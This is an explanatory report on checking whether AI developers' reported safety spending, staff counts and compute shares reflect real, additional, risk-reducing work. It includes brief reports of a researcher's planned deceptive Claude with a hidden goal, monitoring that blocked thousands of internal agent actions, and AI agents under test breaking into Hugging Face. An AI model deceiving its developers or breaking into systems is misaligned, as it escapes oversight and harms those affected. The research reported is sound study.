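# How to verify whether AI developers' safety spending and safety-labelled projects are genuine

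## What companies call safety spending, and four questions to ask about it

The most capable AI models are trained by a small group of companies called frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also pay staff to keep the models from causing harm, and some publish figures for that work. Outsiders have trouble checking the figures because the developer decides what to count and keeps the records, and because much of the work also improves the product. When a developer classifies spending, staff, computing power or a project as safety work, it attaches a safety label, and it is hard to know how much to infer from that label.

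### Where the money goes

The largest cost is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, covers three companies with usable data: Anthropic and the Chinese developers Minimax and Z.ai. Each spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on press reports and could not separate out staffing costs.

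Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing, and the filing gives more detail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion, and free access to Claude, Anthropic's model, for at most an estimated $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The breakdown does not separate safety work from the rest. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool shared by every kind of work and does not disclose how it decides the split.

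In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides such a pool among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research is meant to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety research is meant to make them less likely to cause harm, or to find out how dangerous they are. All three uses compete for the same chips. Gan notes that an inspector can detect and count chips but finds it harder to tell safety research from capability research, and that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

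Much of the rest goes to staff and outside contractors. The contractors include people who rate a model's answers during training, and organisations such as METR and Apollo, which evaluate models independently. Staff can move between spending categories quickly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Dozens had already moved, mostly from the teams that train and run the models.

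### What goes under the label

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, such as requests for help making a pathogen. It overlaps with preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the main model towards answers the raters would favour. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* placed RLHF among the standard techniques "used to improve AI and make it safer". RLHF makes a model better at following instructions, easier to sell, and less likely to give dangerous information unprompted. Because one training run can do all of this, there is no natural way to divide its cost between safety and product development.

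Security work protects the files that hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model operates. Anyone who copies these files can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computer systems or manipulate people on a large scale. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) points out that these tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that does not show the ability in a test may show it in a slightly different setting.

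Interpretability research studies a model's inner workings to learn why it produces its outputs. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. For example, Vox described a project in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, planned a version of Claude with a public goal of answering helpfully and a private goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to see whether ordinary preference training would remove the deception.

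Monitoring means checking what models do once they are at work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it screened every action before the agent could take it and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about 21,000 actions.

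Nobody has settled what belongs on this list. When Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory counted safety papers, it included any article that experts would consider highly relevant to the topic. Applying that rule took judgement, and the researchers interpreted it broadly, counting work on more than threats to human survival. Safety still made up only 2 percent of AI research, Semafor reported in *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Semafor added that technology companies would argue that safety is built into their work. A company that applied this argument to its accounts could label almost any engineering as safety spending.

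### What hangs on it

The unclear boundaries of safety spending matter because some people want to set targets for it. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets towards safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were on safety. The work they wanted funded includes interpretability, danger tests and better oversight of models, but also reducing bias, defending against AI-enabled attacks, and robustness (predictable behaviour in new situations), which customers also pay for. They argued for separate funding because more computing power and bigger models improve capability but are not enough to solve these problems. That argument helps in deciding which work needs money, but it doesn't settle which spending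 counts as safety, so a company that read the list generously would reach one-third well before one that read it strictly.

OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to alignment in 2023, and Anthropic reported a figure of roughly 6 percent of its research compute for one week in July 2026. Both are less than a third, though each is a share of something different. Other proposals would create a safety compute floor, a legal requirement that developers use a minimum share of their compute for safety research.

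In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a more conditional approach. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to build the means to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The Institute suggested defining pacing in two parts. Experts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A developer that crossed a threshold would then face incentives to move staff and compute out of those activities. It could move them to research that makes further automation safer, to society's defences, or simply to customers and new applications.

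The Institute did not argue that the current level of automation justifies such a shift. It wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write guidelines in advance, including on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. In a companion article, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues said they were not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

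Here too, someone has to decide what counts as safety research, and AI systems now do some of that research themselves. The Institute's own report cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety and improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. That work was both automated research and safety research. Under a threshold rule, a developer would have a strong incentive to describe its automated research as safety research.

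In one scenario in Gan's model, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early on, cuts that chance to 51 percent. Gan presents this as a conditional result that rests on judgements about risk, not as a forecast. The result also assumes that the extra compute builds safety knowledge. Product work labelled as safety would take the same compute from customers without producing that reduction in risk.

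### Four questions

A statement that a company spent so much on safety runs together four questions, which need different evidence and can have different answers.

Did the spending happen? Payroll records, invoices and logs of which jobs ran on which chips can settle this, but outsiders seldom see them. For example, the public knows about Anthropic's reassignment of 100 staff only from Amodei's own post.

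Would the project have happened anyway? A counterfactual test counts a project as safety work only if the developer would not have done it without the safety motive, rule or reward in question. The baseline is what the developer would have done otherwise, and spending above it is additional. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the baseline. In the same post, Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that the scale was representative of what AI-driven searches were uncovering across the industry. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would presumably also fix many such issues once it found them.

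Was safety the overriding purpose? Most projects serve several aims, and staff may sincerely disagree about which one comes first. An overriding-purpose test counts a project only if safety decides how it is run when safety conflicts with its other aims. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters that make its weights harder to steal, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These measures serve both safety and commercial aims, so an observer cannot tell which takes priority. The delay that Amodei announced alongside them is better evidence. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, although he said that only a few months often separate the leading US companies. By his account, the safeguards did conflict with the schedule, but an observer would still need to know whether the training could have started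 in November.

A company's legal form does not settle what its safety spending is for. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that as a public benefit corporation it must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty leaves open which should prevail when they conflict. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts an exchange in which Amodei listed decisions in which the company had given something up, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to firms based in China, and remarked that one could suggest ulterior motives for each. Mowshowitz did not think any of them was a nefarious scheme, but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced the decision in several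 cases. His doubt is more about whether Anthropic would have made those decisions anyway than about whether it was sincere.

Did it reduce risk? Well-intentioned safety work that receives real money can still fail to do so. When Hubinger described his deceptive Claude, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned him not to assume the outcome, since ordinary training might remove such deception. The count of 21,000 blocked actions also leaves out how many of them would have done harm and how many harmful actions got through. Capability spillover, the gain in capability that safety research produces as a by-product, may add some risk back.

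A project can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a developer hires guards and engineers to stop rivals from stealing its weights. The spending is real and probably reduces risk, since the same protections keep out criminals and hostile states, but it would have happened anyway and safety was not the reason for it. Now suppose a team spends a year, solely for the sake of safety, on an interpretability method that no customer wants, and the method fails. The work would not have happened without the concern for safety, but it made no model safer, unless the failure spared other researchers from trying the same method.

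Which test matters depends on what the reader wants the figure for. Someone worried about theft of the weights should care whether the security measures work, whatever the motive behind them. A government that funds safety work needs the counterfactual test, because otherwise it may pay for work the company would have done anyway. The Institute for Progress suggests such funding through compute subsidies for alignment teams. The purpose test helps predict what the developer will do next year if safety starts to cost it more.

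### An invented ledger

In this invented example, a company spends $10 billion a year on research and reports $1.2 billion of that, or 12 percent, as safety spending.

| Reported as safety | $ million |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | 300 |
| Security of model files | 250 |
| Danger tests required by law | 200 |
| Preference training that also makes the product better | 250 |
| Interpretability and alignment research | 200 |
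| Total | 1,200 |

Suppose an auditor confirms every payment. The company would have bought much of the security anyway to protect its trade secrets, though security may reduce risk more than any other item. Preference training attracts customers, so the case for counting its $250 million as additional spending is weak. A company whose chatbot explained how to make nerve gas would face lawsuits and lose business, so it would have spent part of the $300 million for refusal training anyway, but an outsider has no obvious way to tell how much. Interpretability and alignment research is the spending most clearly intended for safety, but it may have the least evidence of results.

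The danger tests show why a baseline has to specify which rule is being evaluated. The law that requires them is hypothetical. (The Institute for Progress describes two real state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing risk.) Compared with a world without that hypothetical law, the $200 million may well be additional. If the government then subsidizes safety work and the company claims the subsidy for the same tests, the subsidy has paid for no additional safety work, because the law already required the tests.

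To meet the call for a third, this company would need to spend about $3,333 million on safety, some $2,133 million more than it reports. It could pay for that much new safety research, or it could look through the other $8,800 million in its research budget for existing work to count as safety, such as reliability engineering or the routine checks before a release. Moving work into the safety category without changing it is relabelling, and doing so could raise the company's reported share from 12 percent to 33 percent. If the company then presented that ordinary product work as progress in safety, it would be safetywashing.

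## How safety spending is counted in staff, money and compute

Published figures on real developers are much less detailed than that ledger. Anthropic has released the share of its research compute that went to safety in one week, a business-intelligence firm has estimated how many safety staff four developers employ, and one researcher has counted papers and blog posts. OpenAI promised a share of its compute to safety. These figures measure different things, so a reader can't convert one into another without guessing.

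### Compute in one week of July

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of that work. Anthropic plans to update its statistics regularly.

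To calculate how much compute it spends on safety research, a company has to record which jobs ran on its chips and for how long, identify the research jobs, and decide which of those were safety research. The last step is the hardest. Soni reported that when work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted the compute as capability work, and that the company called its figures conservative for this reason.

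How conservative these figures are depends on how much mixed work there was. Suppose that, on top of the 6 percent of research compute already counted as safety, another 5 percent served both aims equally. A company that counted half of this mixed compute as safety would report 8.5 percent, and one that counted all of it would report 11 percent. A rule for ties also leaves a lot to judgement, since few projects are exact ties. Someone has to decide which way each project leans, and one that leans only slightly towards safety might be counted entirely as safety.

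Anthropic said compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company could assign a tenth of its researchers to safety but a much smaller share of its compute.

One week is also a short sample. If safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute in an ordinary week, and a large training run then adds 50 units of capability work, the safety share drops to 4 percent even though the safety work hasn't changed. Publishing the figures regularly would smooth out such swings. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together, so the July figure is a poor guide to what the company would do under such an agreement.

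Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni and Infobae reported it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out. Five weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* shows how the confusion could arise. After giving the 6 percent figure for safety, it adds, "For AI-driven AI R&D, the share was about 12%," which could be read either way.

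Soni's reading is more likely to be right. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that 6 to 12 percent went to safety, depending on the type of research, which makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. But Ghaffary described them as shares of Anthropic's "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring". This wording replaces research compute with all compute, and safety research with monitoring, which is only one part of it. Someone who read only Ghaffary's version might conclude that Anthropic used up to 12 percent of its chips to monitor its models.

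If Soni's reading is correct, the two figures together also limit how much of the research compute AI-led work could have used. If *a* is AI-led work's share of research compute and *s* is safety's share of the rest, then 0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06. Since *s* can't be negative, AI-led work used at most about half of the research compute. If it used a quarter, safety made up 4 percent of the rest. That share may be lower simply because the rest includes the largest training runs, which would use far more compute than any safety work beside them. The difference therefore wouldn't prove that Anthropic's AI agents are more inclined towards safety work than its human researchers are, or that anyone steers them towards it.

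### Where to put work that serves both aims

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose stricter rules than Anthropic's. Developers would log every job, sort research into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities" using both AI and human classification, and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. A job would count as capabilities work if it had any positive effect on capability, even if it also made models safer. Dean and Larsen admit that this is hard to define precisely, but they think the exact definition matters less than ensuring that no developer can get large capability gains from compute it has classified as non-capabilities. Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, with bigger projects more likely to appear, so that readers could see what the company had included in that category.

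Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, make a similar distinction for a different purpose. Some laws apply only to models whose development used more than a set amount of money or compute, which gives developers a reason to make their totals look small. Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out of these totals any activity that it undertook only to reduce risks to society and that did not improve the model's capabilities. Their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. Because they expect many unclear cases, they would make the developer justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit.

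The counting rule can affect a company's reported safety total more than the work itself does. Suppose an invented company has 100 units of research compute. It uses four units for work that helps only safety, three for work that mainly helps safety but also improves capability somewhat, six for work that helps both equally, and 87 for capability research.

| Rule | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
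|---|---|---|
| No real gain in capability allowed (Dean and Larsen) | 4 | 4% |
| Ties go to capability, and work that mainly helps safety counts in full (one reading of Anthropic's rule) | 4 + 3 | 7% |
| Any benefit to safety is enough | 4 + 3 + 6 | 13% |

Nobody in this example has lied or moved a single job. Deliberate misclassification would come on top.

Total spending needs counting rules too, not just safety spending. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a project, including spending on making data, on training runs it later discards, and on "teacher" models whose answers it uses to train another model. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches and repeated computations. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported direct development cost of under $6 million.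 That figure left out the cost of training R1, the more powerful model that V3 learned from.

Casper and colleagues worried about companies avoiding a legal threshold, but a safety share also tempts developers to understate their total spending, because a smaller total makes the percentage larger. If a developer spent $1 million on safety and reported a total project cost of $6 million, its safety share would be 17 percent. If the report left out work that cost another $44 million, the true share would be 2 percent.

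Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for cost and compute, since a developer can trade one for the other. For example, paying people to write data costs much more than generating it by machine, but avoids a lot of computation. Similarly, a company that hires hundreds of people to probe its models for dangerous behaviour will appear to do a lot of safety work if it is measured in dollars, but little if it is measured in chip-hours. Because Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, anyone who adapted their rules to safety spending would have to add salaries back.

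Under their remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact records don't exist, and would not count the cost of open models and datasets that others give away. Regulators might still count the cost of material that the developer itself had recently released, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then drop its cost from the accounts. Regulators would update the rules regularly as methods changed.

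### Counting people

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion columnist tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies declined to provide numbers, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, 119 of them at Anthropic. The four companies together had more than 11,000 employees, so these people made up a little under 3.4 percent of the total.

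This method can overcount or undercount safety staff. Glass.ai deliberately searched broadly and considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, which would inflate the share. The method could also easily miss people who do safety work but keep no public profile or describe their job as plain engineering. The columnist acknowledged that the count probably left out some relevant staff.

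OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the numbers were too low, but again declined to give their own. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that the figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people there spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI. xAI did not respond.

Anthropic's objection is plausible, since an engineer who builds monitoring for AI agents may sit on an infrastructure team and have a job title that doesn't mention safety. But the objection can't be tested without a number, and a company whose engineers spend almost no time on safety could raise it too. Companies could instead count time rather than people. If 500 engineers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, that equals 50 full-time staff, which a company could report separately from its dedicated teams. Staff would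 have to record honestly how they divide their time.

The share also depends on which employees the total includes. The 11,000 figure covers all employees, including any in sales, law and recruitment. If half of them did research or engineering, the 373 people would be nearly 7 percent of technical staff.

Headcounts can also change quickly. The reassignment that Amodei announced in November would nearly double a safety staff of 119, assuming Glass.ai would have counted everyone who moved. Small teams can also achieve a lot. According to the same column, one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, and roughly a dozen of DeepMind's 4,000 or so people did most of the protein-folding work that earned a Nobel Prize. A headcount is useful for showing how many people a company has assigned to a subject, but it is a weak guide to what they achieve.

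### Counting publications

Publications are easier to count because they are public. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. He used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no, so a title at 51 percent counted fully as safety work. He fitted a trend line to each company's safety share over time.

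OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's showed what Finke called a "very robust downwards trend". He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from 2023, but suggested that its product teams might have started publishing more. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

Readers of Finke's cross-posted version pointed out that he had not collected posts from Anthropic's separate alignment site, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. He accepted the criticism and said he would probably have to make a second version. The omission could have produced the decline. If Anthropic's safety researchers had gradually moved their posts to the alignment site, the count would have fallen even if their output stayed the same.

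Another commenter pointed out that developers rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, a problem that a better search would not fix. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of the first kind and 12 of the second. Safety makes up 40 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its projects. The same commenter noted that DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its safety share by comparison. Finke thought the biggest fault in his count was that he had treated every item as equal, when a blog post might represent a week's work or a year's. He suggested weighting items by number of authors, which would help somewhat but would still leave out unpublished work.

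### OpenAI's 20 percent

In principle, a pledge removes the need to reconstruct past spending, because the company names the share beforehand. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to Gan, the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Press reports in 2024 claimed that the team never received that compute. By then, within a year of the announcement, OpenAI had dissolved the team, and Sutskever and Leike had left.

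This may well have been a broken promise, but the pledge's wording makes that hard to show. OpenAI promised 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date", which was a fixed amount as of mid-2023. If that amount was 100 units and OpenAI's compute then doubled every year, the promised 20 units would make up 2.5 percent of the company's compute by 2026. The Bloomberg columnist, like many people, remembered the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, which would have grown with the company.

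The four-year period creates a second difficulty, because without a yearly schedule a company could provide almost nothing at first and say that most of the compute was coming later. Even if the 2024 reports were accurate, OpenAI could have argued that it had until July 2027. Delay is also harmful in itself, since in Gan's model safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger that follows.

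It was also unclear whose work counted. The pledge was for aligning superintelligent systems, but once the dedicated team was gone, OpenAI could have credited related work elsewhere in the company. To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023, which jobs it later counted, and how many chip-hours those jobs used. OpenAI held all of that information. Former staff could give useful evidence about whether they had been short of chips, but they would not necessarily know the company's total.

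### What the accounts show

Audited accounts may not show how much a developer spends on safety. The compute breakdown in Anthropic's filing has no line for it, and because all the company's work draws on one pool of compute, the company can move compute between uses without making a purchase that an accountant would record.

Press reports of OpenAI's 2025 accounts, cited in the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, put its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, with close to half of those costs going to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI paid Microsoft, but the invoice would be the same whether the chips had run an alignment experiment or trained a better product.

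Anthropic also publishes an annual account of how well it is serving its charter. In the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), co-founder Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The assessment has five headings, all of them goals rather than categories of cost, beginning with "The technical problems of AI safety are solved". The foreword cites results, such as the more than 33,000 serious security flaws that people using Claude found in widely used software. Such results may matter more than spending, but readers can't use them to work out what share of the budget went to safety.

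### One amount, several percentages

Even if developers agreed on which work was safety work, they could report very different shares of it by dividing by different totals. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, of which $5.93 billion was left after serving paying and free users. Suppose all of that remainder went to AI research, and safety's 6 percent share of research compute in one week of July applied to the whole half-year. Safety research then used about $356 million of compute, which is about 4 percent of the total bill.

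| Denominator | Amount | Safety compute as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Total cost, if compute was about half of it | $17.9 billion | 2% |

These numbers are rough. The July week fell just after the half-year ended, and some internal use of Claude surely had nothing to do with AI research. The last row relies on Epoch AI's finding that compute made up more than half of Anthropic's spending, so the real total may have been lower and the share somewhat higher. That row also compares chips alone with a total that includes salaries. If Anthropic's 119 safety staff each cost $1 million a year, adding six months of their pay would raise the share from 2 percent to about 2.3 percent.

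What counts as research compute can also affect policy. Gan's paper asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research, and in his baseline the answer changes when research takes more than 64 percent of compute. He notes that in one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. This matches Anthropic's figures, but the 73 percent includes free access to Claude. Subtracting the highest estimate for free access leaves 66 percent, and if a few percentage points of that were ordinary office use, the research share would fall below 64 percent.

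Dean and Larsen give an illustrative breakdown in which 64 percent of all compute goes to capabilities research and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent sits idle. The other research is 5.9 percent of research compute, 4.3 percent of the compute in use, or 4 percent of all compute. Another 4 percent of all compute runs classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse. A company that counted the classifiers as safety work along with the other research could report 8 percent of all compute. It would have a decent argument, since the classifiers exist to prevent harm, although they aren't research.

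Safety shares are also hard to compare between companies, because "all compute" may not mean the same thing at both. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and books all the revenue, whereas OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. If each company ran 100 units of compute for itself, used six of them for safety, and had another 20 units serving its models through cloud partners, it would report a safety share of 6 percent under OpenAI's old arrangement, which leaves out the 20 units, and 5 percent under Anthropic's, which includes them. Epoch AI adds that a developer may not control the partners' chips and so may be unable to move them to research. That is a fair reason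 to leave them out, provided that both companies do.

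## The counterfactual test of whether the work would have happened anyway

Even a developer that counted its safety work perfectly would be reporting only what it did. The counterfactual test compares that with what the developer would have done otherwise:

additional spending = observed spending − baseline

If a company spends $50 million on a safety team and would otherwise have spent $35 million, $15 million is additional. The same subtraction works for staff or chip-hours, and the result can be negative. Suppose a new rule sets a minimum of $50 million, and a company that had planned to spend $60 million cuts back to the minimum. The additional spending due to the rule is minus $10 million.

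Before estimating the baseline, an analyst has to decide what "otherwise" means.

### What the baseline removes

The company in the invented ledger reported $1,200 million of safety spending. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much of that came from the company's own concern about safety. Her baseline is the same company without that concern but with everything else unchanged, including its customers, the threat of lawsuits and the hypothetical law that requires danger tests. She then estimates how much of each line in the ledger the company would have paid for anyway.

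| Reported as safety | Spent ($ million) | Would have happened anyway | Additional ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 300 | 90% | 30 |
| Security of model files | 250 | 80% | 50 |
| Danger tests required by law | 200 | 100% | 0 |
| Preference training that also makes the product better | 250 | 100% | 0 |
| Interpretability and alignment research | 200 | 20% | 160 |
| Total | 1,200 | 80% | 240 |

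On these estimates, $240 million of the spending is additional, which is a fifth of what the company reported and 2.4 percent of its $10 billion research budget. Interpretability and alignment research makes up two-thirds of the additional spending but only a sixth of the reported total.

Now suppose she removes the law as well as the concern, and thinks the company would still have run 30 percent of the danger tests to reassure customers. The other 70 percent, worth $140 million, now counts as additional, and the total rises to $380 million even though the company has done nothing differently.

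She could also remove other things, such as public pressure. Less of the refusal training would then remain, because some of it happens out of executives' fear of headlines about a chatbot that helped a poisoner. A treasury official deciding whether to renew a safety subsidy would remove only the subsidy, which rewards the label. If the company had approved the whole $1,200 million before it heard of the subsidy, the official's answer would be zero, while $240 million would still be the right answer to the analyst's question.

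Causes can also overlap. Suppose the law and the company's own concern for safety would each be enough to make it run every danger test. If the analyst removes either cause alone, the tests still go ahead, so neither seems to have contributed anything, but removing both eliminates $200 million of testing. Anyone who publishes a figure for additional spending should state which causes they removed from the baseline, and whether they removed them together.

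### Where the test comes from

Applying the counterfactual test to a developer's safety accounts adapts a method from older fields, above all carbon markets, where projects earn credits for cutting emissions and sell those credits to companies and governments. The 2026 proposals for pacing AI development mostly address other questions. Dean and Larsen propose sorting research by its effect on capability, and the Institute for Progress would give developers incentives to move staff and compute out of the riskiest automated research. Amodei has proposed five principles for legislation, which Mathur summarised as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with employee-like access), limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and measures to control the pace of development. A developer could meet several of these requirements with work it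 had already planned.

The Effective Altruism Forum is a site where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources. A 2026 post there, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that commercial incentives determine how much safety work companies are willing to pay for. If a charity funds work that a company would soon have done itself, the company can do less, and the total amount of safety work hardly changes. According to the post, these incentives rose sharply after July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

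The post is advice for donors and contains no procedure for checking a company's claims. The writer also calls the model simplified and finds it plausible that some companies spend money on safety for more than commercial reasons. But the reasoning also applies to company accounts. The more a piece of safety work resembles work companies have commercial reasons to do, the higher its baseline should be.

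### What companies have reason to do unprompted

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) studied those commercial reasons at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They collected 80 safety papers that the three companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them by kind of research. Because companies don't publish all their research, the researchers also considered three things a company could gain from each kind: a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation, and more useful products.

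| Kind of research | Papers | What a company stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability | 19 | Easier recruitment and perhaps better models, but little that customers notice |
| Robustness | 10 | Access to high-stakes uses such as surgery and driving |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
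| Curbing models' tendency to seek power | 3 | Possibly less useful agents |
| Honesty | 3 | Fewer false answers |
| Safety by design (replacing today's methods with provably safer ones) | 2 | No early benefit to products |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Help with privacy law |
| Model organisms (models built with a deliberate flaw, for study) | 1 | Possible bad publicity, regulation and liability |
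| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 | Better cooperation between agents, but unclear blame when things go wrong |
| Control of models that may resist their developer | 0 | Wider use of models that the developer can't fully trust |

Delaney and colleagues left out the values of staff and leaders, although reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive in the founding of all three companies. They thought it was unclear how those values would affect the choice of research, and that companies might become more driven by profit. The omission suits the counterfactual test, because a baseline without the safety motive should exclude such values but still include the law and public pressure.

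The four most common kinds of research account for 69 of the 80 papers, and Delaney and colleagues mostly saw no reason for companies to lose interest in them. They named three kinds that companies had little reason to take up: model organisms, safety by design, and the safety of interacting AI systems. Research on model organisms, such as Hubinger's deceptive version of Claude, may alarm the public and strengthen the case for regulation. If something later goes wrong, it may also help a court find that the company knew of the danger.

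Interpretability research is harder to classify. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggested that this might reflect the company's values and history more than any general incentive. If so, Anthropic's work is additional because it wouldn't have happened without the safety motive, but the same research isn't additional at a rival that did it to attract talented staff. An analyst therefore can't assume that the same percentage of a given kind of research is additional at every company.

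The percentage can also vary within one kind of research, such as human feedback. Preference training benefits companies quickly, so they need no encouragement to do it. Debate, in which two copies of a model argue and a human judges, was years from practical use. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour techniques that would benefit them sooner.

An analysis of incentives can rank projects, but it doesn't produce dollar figures. It supports giving preference training a much higher baseline than speculative alignment research, but it can't establish whether 20 or 40 percent of the alignment research would have happened anyway, a difference of $40 million in the ledger.

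Incentives also change. The study found no company papers on control but predicted more if outside researchers showed that the approach worked. Anthropic now screens what its internal AI agents do, so a 2024 baseline of zero for such monitoring would be badly out of date.

### Other ways to estimate a baseline

Past budgets are easier to work with, but someone has to decide how to project them forward. Suppose the ledger company spent $800 million on safety last year out of a research budget of $5 billion, and $1.2 billion this year out of $10 billion. If the baseline is last year's amount, $400 million of this year's spending is additional. If the baseline is last year's share, 16 percent, the company would have spent $1.6 billion anyway and has fallen $400 million short.

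The staff moves and training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 look impressive compared with the company's recent past. The delay was at least six weeks, and the people who moved included some senior technical leaders. Mathur reported that Amodei said no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays "costly" and announced them 11 days after the company's stock-market debut.

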